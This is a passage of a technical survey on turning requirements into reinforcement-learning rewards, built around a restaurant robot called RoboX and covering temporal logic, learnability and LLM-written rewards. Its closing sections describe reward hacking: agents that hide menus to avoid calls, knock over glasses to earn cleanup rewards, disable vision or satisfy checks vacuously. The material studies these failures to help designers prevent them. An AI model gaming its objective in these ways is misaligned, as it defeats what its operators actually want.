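*Several objectives.* A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. This excludes maximising the worst of several returns, or maximising one while keeping another above a limit. Suppose one policy earns 10 points at table 1 and none at table 2, and another does the reverse. A third policy chooses between them by tossing a coin each evening, so it averages 5 points at each table. If the owner judges policies by the lower of the two averages, the third is best. But under any single reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the third policy's expected return is halfway between those of the other two, so it can never beat both. Memory would help only if the owner cared about the lower total on each evening,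 because RoboX could then record both totals and receive the lower one as its reward at closing time.

*Aversion to risk.* An owner might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a function such as the square root to the total, which makes the certain outcome worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward cannot reproduce this effect. If two rewards rank all conceivable runs identically and γ is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. They except environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state and the state therefore determines the whole history. Memory that records the whole history in the state therefore solves this problem, but the number of states may become enormous.

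Some requirements concern what the agent could do. For example, "RoboX must always be able to get back to its charger" does not require it ever to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They prove that each modal task has an equivalent reward in any particular environment but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all environments. Recording the past doesn't help, because the record does not show which moves remain possible. An engineer who knows the restaurant can list the states from which RoboX can reach the charger and require it to stay in them. Linear temporal logic has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

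A temporal requirement on its own avoids these limits. P is an average over runs, so with enough memory and a fixed closing time, a reward at the end of each successful run encodes P exactly. An endless run has no closing time, which makes both encoding and learning harder.

### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which formulas an agent can be guaranteed to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose P is within ε of the highest possible. The number of samples may depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

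They proved that such a guarantee is possible only for finitary formulas, which can always be decided true or false within some fixed number of steps. "S is true for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually S" and "always S" are not. "Whenever table 1 asks to order, RoboX is there within four steps" is not finitary either, because another request can always come, but it becomes finitary if the evening is limited to 1,000 steps.

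In a restaurant version of the argument, RoboX must eventually reach its charger. There are two stiff doors, one leading to the charger and the other to a storeroom that RoboX cannot leave, and it is not told which is which. Each attempt to open either door succeeds with probability *p*. The best policy is to keep trying the door to the charger, which gets RoboX there with probability 1 however small *p* is.

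During training, RoboX can try both doors and go back to the start if it gets trapped. But if no door opens in *N* attempts, it has learned nothing about where they lead. For at least one of the two possible layouts, its chance of choosing well is then no better than 50%. The probability that no door opens is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, so the guarantee requires ½(1 − *p*)*ᴺ* ≤ δ, or

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

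For δ = 0.05, this is 22 attempts if *p* is 0.1, about 2,300 if *p* is 0.001, and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. Since RoboX is not given *p*, no number of attempts is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of environments for every other non-finitary formula, using a loop that a run can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is true. They also tested several published algorithms with *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

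Discounted rewards avoid this problem by making the choice of door unimportant. If *p* is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, the right door is worth about 0.01 and the wrong one 0, so either choice is close to optimal. A closing time has a similar effect. If *p* is one in a million and the evening lasts 1,000 steps, the right door opens on only about one evening in 1,000.

Yang and colleagues describe four ways to proceed:

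- use a finitary requirement;
- accept a best-effort guarantee, where the algorithm reports the ε it has achieved, which may be a useless 1;
- assume something about the environment, such as a minimum for every transition probability that is not zero;
- replace the formula with a similar objective that is easier to learn.

If the minimum is known to be 0.01, for example, 230 attempts at the doors are enough for δ = 0.05. In a restaurant with regular closing times, a finitary requirement is usually also closest to what the owner means.

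### Rewards for infinitely many visits

For systems that do run indefinitely, researchers have looked for rewards that approach the original formula. The automaton for "always eventually table 1 pays" accepts a run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often. An early method, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), used automata that also have states a run may visit only finitely often. It gave positive rewards for visiting the accepting states and negative rewards for visiting these other states. According to Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal policy under such rewards may not satisfy the formula with certainty, even when another policy does.

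A 2019 method by Hahn and colleagues turns the problem into reaching a single final state. Whenever a run visits an accepting state, it has a small probability *r* of moving to the final state and earning a reward of 1. A run that keeps visiting accepting states is certain to get there eventually, while a run with only *m* visits gets there with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵐ*, which shrinks to 0 as *r* does. The method uses no discounting, so standard Q-learning can settle on wrong values. For instance, if all its estimates start at 1, it never lowers them.

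Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues therefore add discounting that depends on the state. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues later used for signal temporal logic, each accepting state gives a reward of *r* and discounts future rewards by a factor of 1 − *r*. Every other state gives no reward and discounts less, by a factor of 1 − *r*². The table shows the returns for two runs, first one that satisfies the formula and then one that does not.

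| *r* | An accepting state every 10 steps, forever | 10 accepting states in a row, then none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The ranking is wrong at *r* = 0.1, but as *r* shrinks, the return approaches 1 for runs that satisfy the formula and 0 for the others, so J approaches P. This requires the second discount factor. If we discounted by 1 − *r* in every state, the first run's return would approach 0.1, the share of its time in accepting states.

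The limit makes the reward faithful for a small enough *r*. In a finite environment, the agent only has to choose among finitely many policies, so there is a smallest gap *d* between different values of P. Once every J is within *d*/2 of the corresponding P, a policy with a lower P cannot have the highest J.

But *d* depends on the transition probabilities, so the engineer does not know how small *r* has to be. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents can learn such objectives with a guarantee at any fixed *r*, but no fixed *r* is faithful in every environment. A small *r* also requires the agent to look far ahead. At *r* = 0.01, the discounting outside accepting states takes effect over roughly 10,000 steps. In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 and trained for 100,000 episodes on a grid where the product had only 80 states. The robot learned to avoid a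 short route with a 20% risk of entering an unsafe state.

The guarantee also depends on the automaton. Some automata must guess the future, for example that S will hold from now on. For LTL, there are automata in which guessing does not lower the best achievable probability of satisfaction, but researchers do not know whether every formula of signal temporal logic has one. For those formulas, Bozkurt and colleagues guarantee only that the expected return is a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, so a policy with a higher probability of satisfying the formula may have a lower return.

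### Long-run averages

Another approach drops discounting and maximises the average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that this cannot work without memory, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the car goes there once and then stays at home forever, its long-run average is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves home has the same average, so no reward on the plain states can distinguish the two, even if the transition probabilities are known.

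A reward machine that tracks whether the car has visited the station zero times, once or more than once solves the problem by giving 1 point per step while the count is one. The average reward is then the probability that the car visits the station exactly once. The paper proves that a faithful reward machine exists for every ω-regular requirement, including every LTL formula.

This is compatible with the 2021 theorem by Alur and others, which rules out a faithful average-reward machine for "infinitely often S", because that theorem covers machines that receive only the propositions true at each step. The machines in the 2024 paper read the environment's actual transitions, so the engineer no longer has one machine that works unchanged in every restaurant. The limit on learning from finitely many samples still applies.

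*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) develops average-reward learning for continuing tasks, which do not divide into episodes. This suits a robot that learns while it works, because nobody has to return it to a starting state. But if RoboX can get trapped in the storeroom, no method can guarantee success without resets, because RoboX may get trapped the first time it chooses a wrong door.

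### Changing what the formula means

The remaining proposals build discounting into the logic itself. In the version of discounted LTL studied by Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below one, and a formula has a value between 0 and 1:

- "eventually S" is worth λ*ⁿ* if S first becomes true after *n* steps, and 0 if it never does;
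- "always S" is worth 1 − λ*ⁿ* if S first fails after *n* steps, and 1 if it never does;
- "and" takes the lower of two values.

An agent can learn any such formula with a guarantee, because late events hardly affect the formula's value. With λ = 0.98, nothing after step 228 can change it by more than 0.01. If all operators in the formula share the same λ, some reward machine also has a discounted return exactly equal to the formula's value. For "always S", this machine gives 1 − λ per step until the first failure. Except for a constant factor, this is the discounted reward that was not faithful to the ordinary formula. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the agent first waits for a random time, and the longer it waited, the longer it should stay in the next state.

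The engineer gives up the requirement's original meaning. "Eventually" now means "the sooner the better", and "always" means "delay failure as long as possible". At λ = 0.9, certain success after ten steps is still worth only 0.349, less than an immediate 60% chance of success. Contradictions also become harder to notice. No run can satisfy "always in the dining room, and eventually outside it", but at λ = 0.99 RoboX can score about 0.5 by staying in the dining room for 69 steps and then leaving.

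Littman and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar logic, geometric LTL, in which each operator has a fixed chance, say 1%, of expiring at each step. "Always S" succeeds if it expires before S fails, and "eventually S" fails if it expires before S becomes true.

Expiry makes small risks count in proportion to their size. The two earlier policies have a 0.1% and a 0.05% chance per step of letting the battery run down, so over an endless run both have zero probability of satisfying ordinary "always charged". With a 1% chance of expiry per step, their probabilities of success are about 91% and 95%, so the safer policy ranks higher. Small errors in an agent's estimates of these risks also change the probabilities of success only slightly.

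Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of geometric LTL is unclear when operators are nested. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines it formally by giving each operator its own independent series of random expiry events. It also proves that learning with a guarantee is possible whenever a program can compute how many steps are enough to determine an objective's value to any desired accuracy. Expiring formulas meet this condition because they are very likely to have expired after enough steps. But, like discounting, they favor early success. If "eventually" has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, success that is certain after ten steps arrives before the operator expires with probability 0.349.

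## From an English sentence to a formal requirement

The encodings so far all start from a precise requirement. A restaurant owner is more likely to say "after a table orders, bring the food while it is hot". This sentence doesn't specify what starts the obligation, how long RoboX has to bring the food, or whether the rule applies once or every time.

### Four readings of one sentence

An engineer could reasonably write any of the formulas below, where G means "always", F means "eventually" and the arrow means "if … then". "Order" is true only on the step when table 1 orders, "ready" only on the step when the kitchen finishes a dish, and "deliver" only on the step when RoboX delivers one. "Hot" describes the dish RoboX is delivering.

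| Reading | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | G(order → F(deliver and hot)) | After each order, a hot dish eventually arrives |
| Every dish | G(ready → F≤4 deliver) | RoboX delivers within four steps of a dish being ready |
| First order | G(not order) or F(order and F(deliver and hot)) | If the table ever orders, at least one hot dish arrives afterwards |
| No cold food | G(deliver → hot) | RoboX never delivers a cold dish |

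Suppose table 1 orders soup on step 1, the soup is ready on step 3, and RoboX delivers it hot on step 5. On step 6 the table orders a pie, and the evening continues in one of three ways:

- late but hot: the pie is ready on step 8, and RoboX delivers it under a cover, still hot, on step 13;
- quick but cold: the pie is ready on step 8, and RoboX delivers it on step 11, already cold;
- no pie: the kitchen never makes it.

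| Reading | Late but hot | Quick but cold | No pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | true | false | false |
| Every dish | false | true | true |
| First order | true | true | true |
| No cold food | true | false | true |

No two readings agree on all three endings. "Every order" makes RoboX responsible for the kitchen, while "every dish" uses four steps as a substitute for temperature and fails when a dish cools faster than expected. "Every order" is also weaker than it looks, because one hot delivery can count for two orders. If the table orders soup and pie together and only the soup arrives, the formula is still true. The engineer can prevent this by using separate propositions for each dish.

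After choosing a formula, somebody still has to define its symbols, for example by deciding that "hot" means above 60 degrees at the table. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that an agent cannot interpret a formal task without a labelling function, which connects the task's symbols to states of the environment. Their agents learn this function from example runs already marked with the correct symbols.

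### Patterns and controlled English

Pattern catalogues give engineers ready-made formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 1999 catalogue by Dwyer and others, drawing on industrial and academic examples, and a later one by Menghi and others, drawing on hundreds of natural-language descriptions of robot missions.

Dwyer's catalogue separates the pattern (what must happen) from the scope (the part of the run where it must happen). The "every order" reading is a response pattern over the whole run, while the "first order" reading is an existence pattern whose scope begins at the first order. The English word "after" allows both readings, but an engineer using the catalogue has to pick one.

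Controlled English limits vocabulary and grammar so that every permitted sentence has one formal meaning. NASA's requirements tool FRET, for instance, has separate fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response. "When the kitchen finishes a dish, RoboX shall within 4 steps deliver it" can then only mean that RoboX must deliver every finished dish within 4 steps.

Structure of this kind can help people who have never studied logic. In a user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without that background used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe behaviour as formal queries on finite runs. They generally understood the results, though some had trouble with the syntax for constraints. But the engineer cannot tell from a template which reading the owner wants. If the owner cares about temperature, the FRET sentence above is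 precise but expresses the wrong requirement.

### Goal refinement and GO4RES

Goal refinement breaks a broad goal into subgoals until each one is something a system can measure. Chan, Zilberman and Cheng (2026), in *GO4RES*, use the resulting tree to generate a reward function. Their main example is a rover that learns to park:

1. *Decomposition.* "Park autonomously" splits into parking in an open spot, avoiding collisions, finishing quickly and finding a spot with enough space. Some of these split again.
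2. *Utility functions.* Each goal at the bottom of the tree gets a function that turns a sensor reading into a number between 0 and 1, such as the pressure on the rover's bumper.
3. *Weights.* Each edge of the tree has a weight, normally 1. Avoiding collisions has a weight of 3 and finding enough space 0.5.
4. *Compilation.* A program works up the tree and combines the numbers. "And" becomes a weighted average, and "or" becomes a minimum or maximum.

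The agent minimises the result, so 0 is the best score. For the rover, the formula is

(1 × parking + 3 × collisions + 1 × time + 0.5 × space) / 5.5,

where "collisions" is the average of the bumper pressure and a score for being close to objects. An engineer can change a priority by editing a weight in the tree, and can trace every term in the formula back to a goal.

In KAOS, an "and" goal fails if any of its subgoals fails, but in an average, doing well on one subgoal can make up for failing another. Suppose a careful rover has a time penalty of 0.8 and touches nothing, while a hasty one has a time penalty of 0.2 but hits something with a pressure of 0.2. All else being equal, the hasty rover gets the better score, because it saves 0.6 on time and loses 3 × ½ × 0.2 = 0.3 on the collision (before the division by 5.5). Raising the collision weight from 3 to 7 would reverse this, but the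 hasty rover would still score better if it hit the object half as hard.

A weighted average suits goals that the owner is willing to trade off against each other, such as speed and neat parking. For conditions that every run must meet, an engineer could use the lowest subgoal score instead, as robustness scores do. In the restaurant, averaging "delivered" and "hot" would give RoboX half the full score for delivering a cold pie.

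The rover's "or" has a different problem. Its closeness score is

min(0.3 × (1 − lidar distance), 1 × (1 − radar distance)),

with distances scaled from 0 to 1. Chan and colleagues chose the minimum to keep the rover away from the nearest object. But because low scores are good, the minimum can ignore that object. If the lidar's nearest object is at 0.9 and the radar's is at 0.1, the two terms are 0.03 and 0.9, and the formula returns 0.03. The weight of 0.3 is supposed to express low trust in the lidar in fog, yet it makes the lidar's term smaller and therefore more likely to determine the result. A maximum would fix both faults. The paper has no training results that might have revealed them.

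### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman and colleagues studied the mistakes people make in linear temporal logic. They had 90 students write and answer questions, then tested the most revealing questions on three more groups: 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, or a toy locomotive. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

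| Group | English to formula | Formula to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G, the operator for "always". Without it, a requirement about "every order" applies only to the first step of the evening, so if nobody orders on that step, the formula is true whatever RoboX does later.

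Another mistake concerned events that should happen exactly once. For "RoboX visits the office exactly once", people tended to write the equivalent of "eventually, RoboX is in the office and never there again". A run with five visits satisfies this, because the condition holds at the last visit. Four of the researchers and 15 students in the two later groups made this mistake.

Using English words as operator names also caused errors. The software the 57 students used called the "next" operator "after", so "after(red)" meant that the red light is on at the next step. Some students put "after" between two conditions, as in ordinary English. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a meaning the students did not intend, because it treated a space between two terms as "and". Its developers have since agreed to change this rule.

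When translating formulas into English, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 forgot that "until" requires its second condition to happen eventually. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another misreading, that the first condition must stop when the second begins. On that reading, "RoboX stays out of the office until table 1 has paid" would require RoboX to enter the office at the moment of payment. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the catalogue of errors to formulas on finite runs.

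These participants mostly worked on short formulas without software to test them, so practising engineers may catch some of their own mistakes. However, checking a finished formula is hard as well. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to validate specifications in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 cases and had to choose one of three answers:

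- every plan that meets the specification wins the game;
- no plan can meet it;
- some plans meet it but lose.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred specifications in English text to formulas or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

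Participants tended to approve whatever specification they saw. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. Similarly, an owner checking "every dish" may picture a quick, hot delivery and approve the formula without thinking of the cold pie.

The researchers recommend showing people several specifications to choose from, with example runs. Judging single runs does seem easier. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a run satisfied a formula, only about 12%, 3% and 14% of the three groups' answers suggested a misconception.

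*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that requires even less from the user, who only labels runs as acceptable or not and never sees a formula. The method can start from millions of candidate formulas, and each label eliminates all those inconsistent with it. In the restaurant example, accepting "late but hot" rules out "every dish", and rejecting "no pie" rules out "first order" and "no cold food". These two labels leave only "every order".

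This method can choose the wrong formula if the right one isn't among the candidates or the runs don't distinguish between them. Suppose the owner doesn't blame RoboX for the kitchen's failures and so accepts "no pie" and "late but hot", but rejects "quick but cold". Only "no cold food" fits these judgments, and a robot that never delivers anything satisfies it. The owner probably wants G(ready → F(deliver and hot)), which was not on the list. To separate the two formulas, the owner would also have to judge a run in which the pie is ready and RoboX leaves it in the kitchen.

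### Language models as translators

Language models can draft the formula instead, but according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), they are prone to errors and need accurate human supervision. The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that such supervision is unreliable. Software can catch contradictions by checking whether at least one run satisfies a formula, but all four readings of the owner's sentence would pass. A benchmark with one reference formula per sentence is too strict, because it would count three of the four as wrong.

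A language model can also skip the formula and write the reward function as code. Such systems usually need a human-defined measure of success to tell good rewards from bad ones. LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso, 2025) removes this requirement by having language models derive the measures from descriptions of the system and the task. This saves work, but if the model misreads "while it is hot" in the same way when it writes the reward and when it derives the measure, a bad reward can get a good score.

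### Direct prompting and learned weights

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested how well a model can write a reward function from a description alone. They used simulators for three tasks, each with two existing reward functions to reproduce:

- *pandemic*: setting lockdown rules over 192 steps, with or without an extra penalty for tightening them when infections are low;
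- *glucose*: giving insulin to a diabetes patient over 5,760 steps, to minimise either health risks or costs;
- *traffic*: controlling self-driving cars on a highway over 300 steps, for speed, safe distances and smoothness, or for speed alone.

The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how similarly two reward functions rank the same 500 runs. It is the share of pairs of runs that both functions rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings score about 0, and reversed rankings score −1. If there are no ties, a score of 0.85 means that both functions rank about 92% of pairs in the same order.

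In direct prompting, Gemini 3 wrote the reward function itself. It was given no description of the objectives, a realistic description that a careful person might write, or a detailed description written by another model that had been given the true reward's code.

The researchers' alternative, EARS, uses the language model differently:

1. Two copies of the model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a run.
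2. A program invents runs by choosing totals at random from these ranges. It never uses the simulator.
3. A labeller says which of two invented runs is better. The program picks pairs that differ in at most two features and whose order is still uncertain given the earlier answers.
4. The program fits a weight for each feature to these preferences.

For the next table, the labeller was also Gemini 3, and it used the same description as direct prompting. The scores are averages over three repetitions.

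| Task | Realistic: direct | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: direct | Detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no extra penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, several aims | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

More detailed descriptions did not reliably improve direct prompting. On the glucose task for health, it scored 0.16 with no description and only slightly higher, 0.21, with the detailed one. On the pandemic task with the extra penalty, it scored no more than 0.14 with the detailed description, compared with 0.32 for EARS.

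One reason may be that the detailed descriptions were incomplete. The pandemic description gave the exact relative weights of the penalties but described the infection level only as "negligible or very low", whereas the true reward used a threshold of 0.5% of the population. The penalty for tightening the rules when there were almost no infections was up to 10 points, compared with 0.1 for a step of the strictest lockdown, so a wrong threshold could change the ranking considerably.

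Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran EARS with preferences computed from the true reward. With 2,000 preferences, it scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic tasks and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two glucose tasks. When the program generated synthetic runs from the simulator's raw variables instead of the chosen features, the glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. These results may be somewhat too high because the researchers fitted the simulated labeller to the same runs they used for final scoring. Nobody has yet tested whether people can compare synthetic runs, some of which are physically impossible.

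A high coefficient also doesn't prove that the encoding is faithful. The 500 runs came from agents training on the true reward, so they may not include the loophole that an agent training on the new reward would find.

The coefficient can also help people who set weights by hand. In an experiment in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants adjusted eight reward weights. Those who received feedback based on the coefficient produced policies that succeeded more often, and they rated the mental workload 30% lower.

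### Rewards for subtasks

All six of these true rewards are sums over single steps, and none uses anything earlier than the previous step. The owner's sentence is about order, so its reward needs some memory. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a model write two rewards for an agent that works through subtasks. The high-level reward for choosing the next subtask can depend on the previous subtask, and the low-level reward for single actions can depend on the current one.

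They compared this with a single flat reward on the current state and action, using GPT-4o to write 24 candidates of each kind per domain. The table shows what share of the policies that completed the task also followed the wishes perfectly.

| Domain | Wishes | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching; avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
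| iTHOR | Alternate between apples and eggs; stay away from a stool when handling an egg | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

Thirty people also watched videos of the agents and rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing which reward each had used. For delivering one type of supply at a time, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.76 and the flat ones 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

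In Rescue World and iTHOR, the flat reward had no access to the previous delivery, and GPT-4o often invented a nonexistent variable for it. Adding that variable to the state might have closed much of the gap, so these two domains do not show that the hierarchy itself is better. The kitchen is stronger evidence because a flat reward could express the chopping order there. Only one candidate did so correctly, since the model had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. With subtasks such as "chop onion", the model could refer to the vegetables by name.

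## Rewards for states and events nobody intended

The optimal policy is the one with the highest return, and it may achieve that return in a way the engineer who wrote the reward did not foresee. Four faults make this possible.

| Fault | Formal cause | Restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Loose condition | The rewarded condition is also true in states the owner does not want | RoboX earns its reward for reaching table 1, then leaves without taking the order |
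| Prevented trigger | "If A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent can keep A false | RoboX loses points for slow service, so it hides the menus and fewer customers order |
| Manufactured trigger | B earns a reward only after A, and the agent can make A true | RoboX earns points for wiping up spills, so it knocks over a glass |
| Idle success | A run in which the agent does nothing already passes the check | A customer orders a dish that has sold out. The correct order list is empty, as it would be if RoboX had never come to the table |

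*MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these faults with a single cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward for seeing no dirt, it may learn to disable its vision, because the condition "no dirt in view" also holds when the robot can't see. Rewarding it for cleaning up instead removes this loose condition but introduces a manufactured trigger, since the robot may make a mess in order to clean it up.

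### Conditions that are true too often

The requirement for table 1 has a loose condition, because RoboX can be at the table without taking the order. Under the version without a deadline, `achieve location=atTable1 if table1=requested`, RoboX can earn 100 points by walking away and coming back, as it could with the waving customer. Here it can repeat this all evening, because the table's status stays "requested" until it takes the order. Rewarding the change to "received" fixes the problem, because taking the order then earns the reward and ends the request.

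A robot can also meet its specification by acting when nobody has asked it to. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the example of an arbiter, generated from temporal-logic formulas, that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. It must never grant access to both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. One valid solution ignores the requests and alternates between the two grants forever. RoboX could likewise walk back and forth between tables 1 and 2 all evening, which would answer every call but also disturb people who had not called.

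As a possible repair, Kress-Gazit and Torfah change "if there is a request, there is eventually a grant" to "there is a request if and only if there is eventually a grant". No arbiter can meet this requirement if it is read literally. A grant on step 5 makes "eventually a grant" true on every step from 1 to 5, so a request must arrive on each of those steps, and the arbiter does not control the requests. A formula about the past works better, such as one that lets the arbiter grant access only if a request has arrived since the last grant.

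### Preventing the trigger

If nobody calls all evening, RoboX satisfies "if a customer calls, RoboX comes within four steps" without going anywhere. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and hardware verification engineers have long known about it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding by Beer and others that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They also reported that such a pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

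A circuit does not look for ways to pass vacuously, but a learning agent may, depending on how the engineer encodes the requirement. Suppose RoboX answers 90% of calls in time. One more call then changes its expected return as follows:

- with 100 points for each call answered in time, the return rises by 90;
- with a penalty of 100 for each missed call, it falls by 10;
- with a single reward at closing time for answering every call in time, it falls by a tenth.

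RoboX can expect more reward from more calls under the first encoding, and from fewer calls under the other two. Under the closing-time reward, it succeeds on 35% of evenings with ten calls and on 81% of evenings with two. In the restaurant model, seated customers are much less likely to order if they have not seen a menu, so a robot in charge of the menus could reduce the number of calls by withholding menus. A penalty for missed deadlines was equivalent to a larger reward for met ones only because RoboX could not influence the number of requests.

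Robustness scores can make prevention even more attractive. Li and colleagues score "if A then B" as the higher of the scores for B and "not A". Suppose RoboX must move slower than 0.5 metres per second whenever it is within 1 metre of a customer. It scores 0.3 if it passes a customer at 0.2 metres per second, but 4 at any speed if it stays 5 metres away from everybody.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often trained agents satisfy a requirement vacuously. In the main test, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. If it enters a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two paths of eight moves succeed, one through both squares and one that avoids "act". To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the reset condition into "never enter act". A successful run that also satisfies this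 stricter formula never entered "act", so it met the reset condition vacuously.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each of three rewards. Agents rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the formula, succeeded vacuously more often than other agents that performed equally well, by an average of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 33). Agents that also received rewards for progress towards satisfying the formula succeeded vacuously 17 points less often than comparable agents. These two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference must come from the learning process. A third reward, which ignored the formula, made no clear difference. The effect appeared in only one small grid world. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the maintenance warning, so none showed that it would go back for maintenance.

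Bacchiani recommends choosing the policy that exercises the condition and adding tests that force the trigger to occur. Whether this is good advice depends on the trigger. "If a customer calls, RoboX comes" and "if RoboX spills something, it mops up" have the same logical form, but the owner would want RoboX to prevent spills, not calls. A program can detect vacuous success, but a person has to decide whether the agent was supposed to prevent the trigger.

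### Undoing work in order to repeat it

Elrakaiby and colleagues use a toy model with two yes-or-no variables, *x* and *y*, to show how their framework builds an MDP. In a restaurant, *x* could mean "table 1 is clean". When *x* is false, one action costs 10 and makes *x* true with probability 0.8. When *x* is true, another action costs 5 and makes it false. The only requirement is `achieve x if !x reward 100`, where `!x` means "not *x*".

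The paper does not work out the toy's best policy, so the numbers below are newly calculated from its rules, leaving out an event that can also make *x* true. The result depends on when the requirement takes effect again after the agent undoes *x*. The appendix gives the update rule for only one requirement type, which is not this one, but describes the rest as similar. Since updates use the new values of the variables, the requirement takes effect as soon as *x* becomes false, and the next successful attempt earns 100 points.

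One cycle has two parts:

- undoing *x* takes one step and costs 5;
- redoing it takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps on average, costs 12.5 and earns 100.

The loop earns the agent 82.5 points every 2.25 steps, or about 36.7 per step, while leaving *x* true earns 0. At γ = 0.98, the loop is worth about 1,810, and it is worth more than leaving *x* true at any discount factor above about 0.07. If the requirement came back into force one step later, the agent would only have to wait, and the loop would still earn about 25.4 per step. Including the event reduces the original rate from 36.7 to about 34.3 per step.

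This is the example of the cleaning robot that makes a mess, with numerical rewards and penalties added. A planner finds the loop at once because it can calculate what follows from undoing *x*. A learning agent first has to find it by chance, because undoing *x* appears to lose 5 points until *x* becomes true again. The requirement `achieve table1=received if table1=requested` has the same form but creates no such loop, because RoboX has no action that turns "received" back into "requested".

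The next table shows what four remedies do to the toy, in points per step.

| Reward rule | Undo and redo | Leave *x* true |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.7 | 0 |
| Only the first achievement counts, and the agent has already had that reward | −7.8 | 0 |
| Extra reward of 40 for each step on which *x* stays true | 36.7 | 40 |
| Undoing *x* costs 90 instead of 5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Extra penalty of 100 whenever *x* becomes false | −7.8 | 0 |

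All four stop the loop, but each has side effects or leaves other faults in place.

*First-occurrence rewards* also remove any reason to clean the table again after the next customers use it. If the table is clean at the start and RoboX has not yet received its one reward, the robot still gains 82.5 points by dirtying the table once and cleaning it. The problems of loose conditions and idle success remain. An engineer could instead reward the first cleaning after each spill, but this stops the loop of dirtying and cleaning only if RoboX cannot cause spills.

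Adding a maintain clause in the toy example requires an extra reward of more than 36.7 per step. This reward makes idle success worse, because RoboX earns points for standing beside a clean table. It also gives RoboX a reason to prevent the trigger, since a table stays clean longest if nobody eats there.

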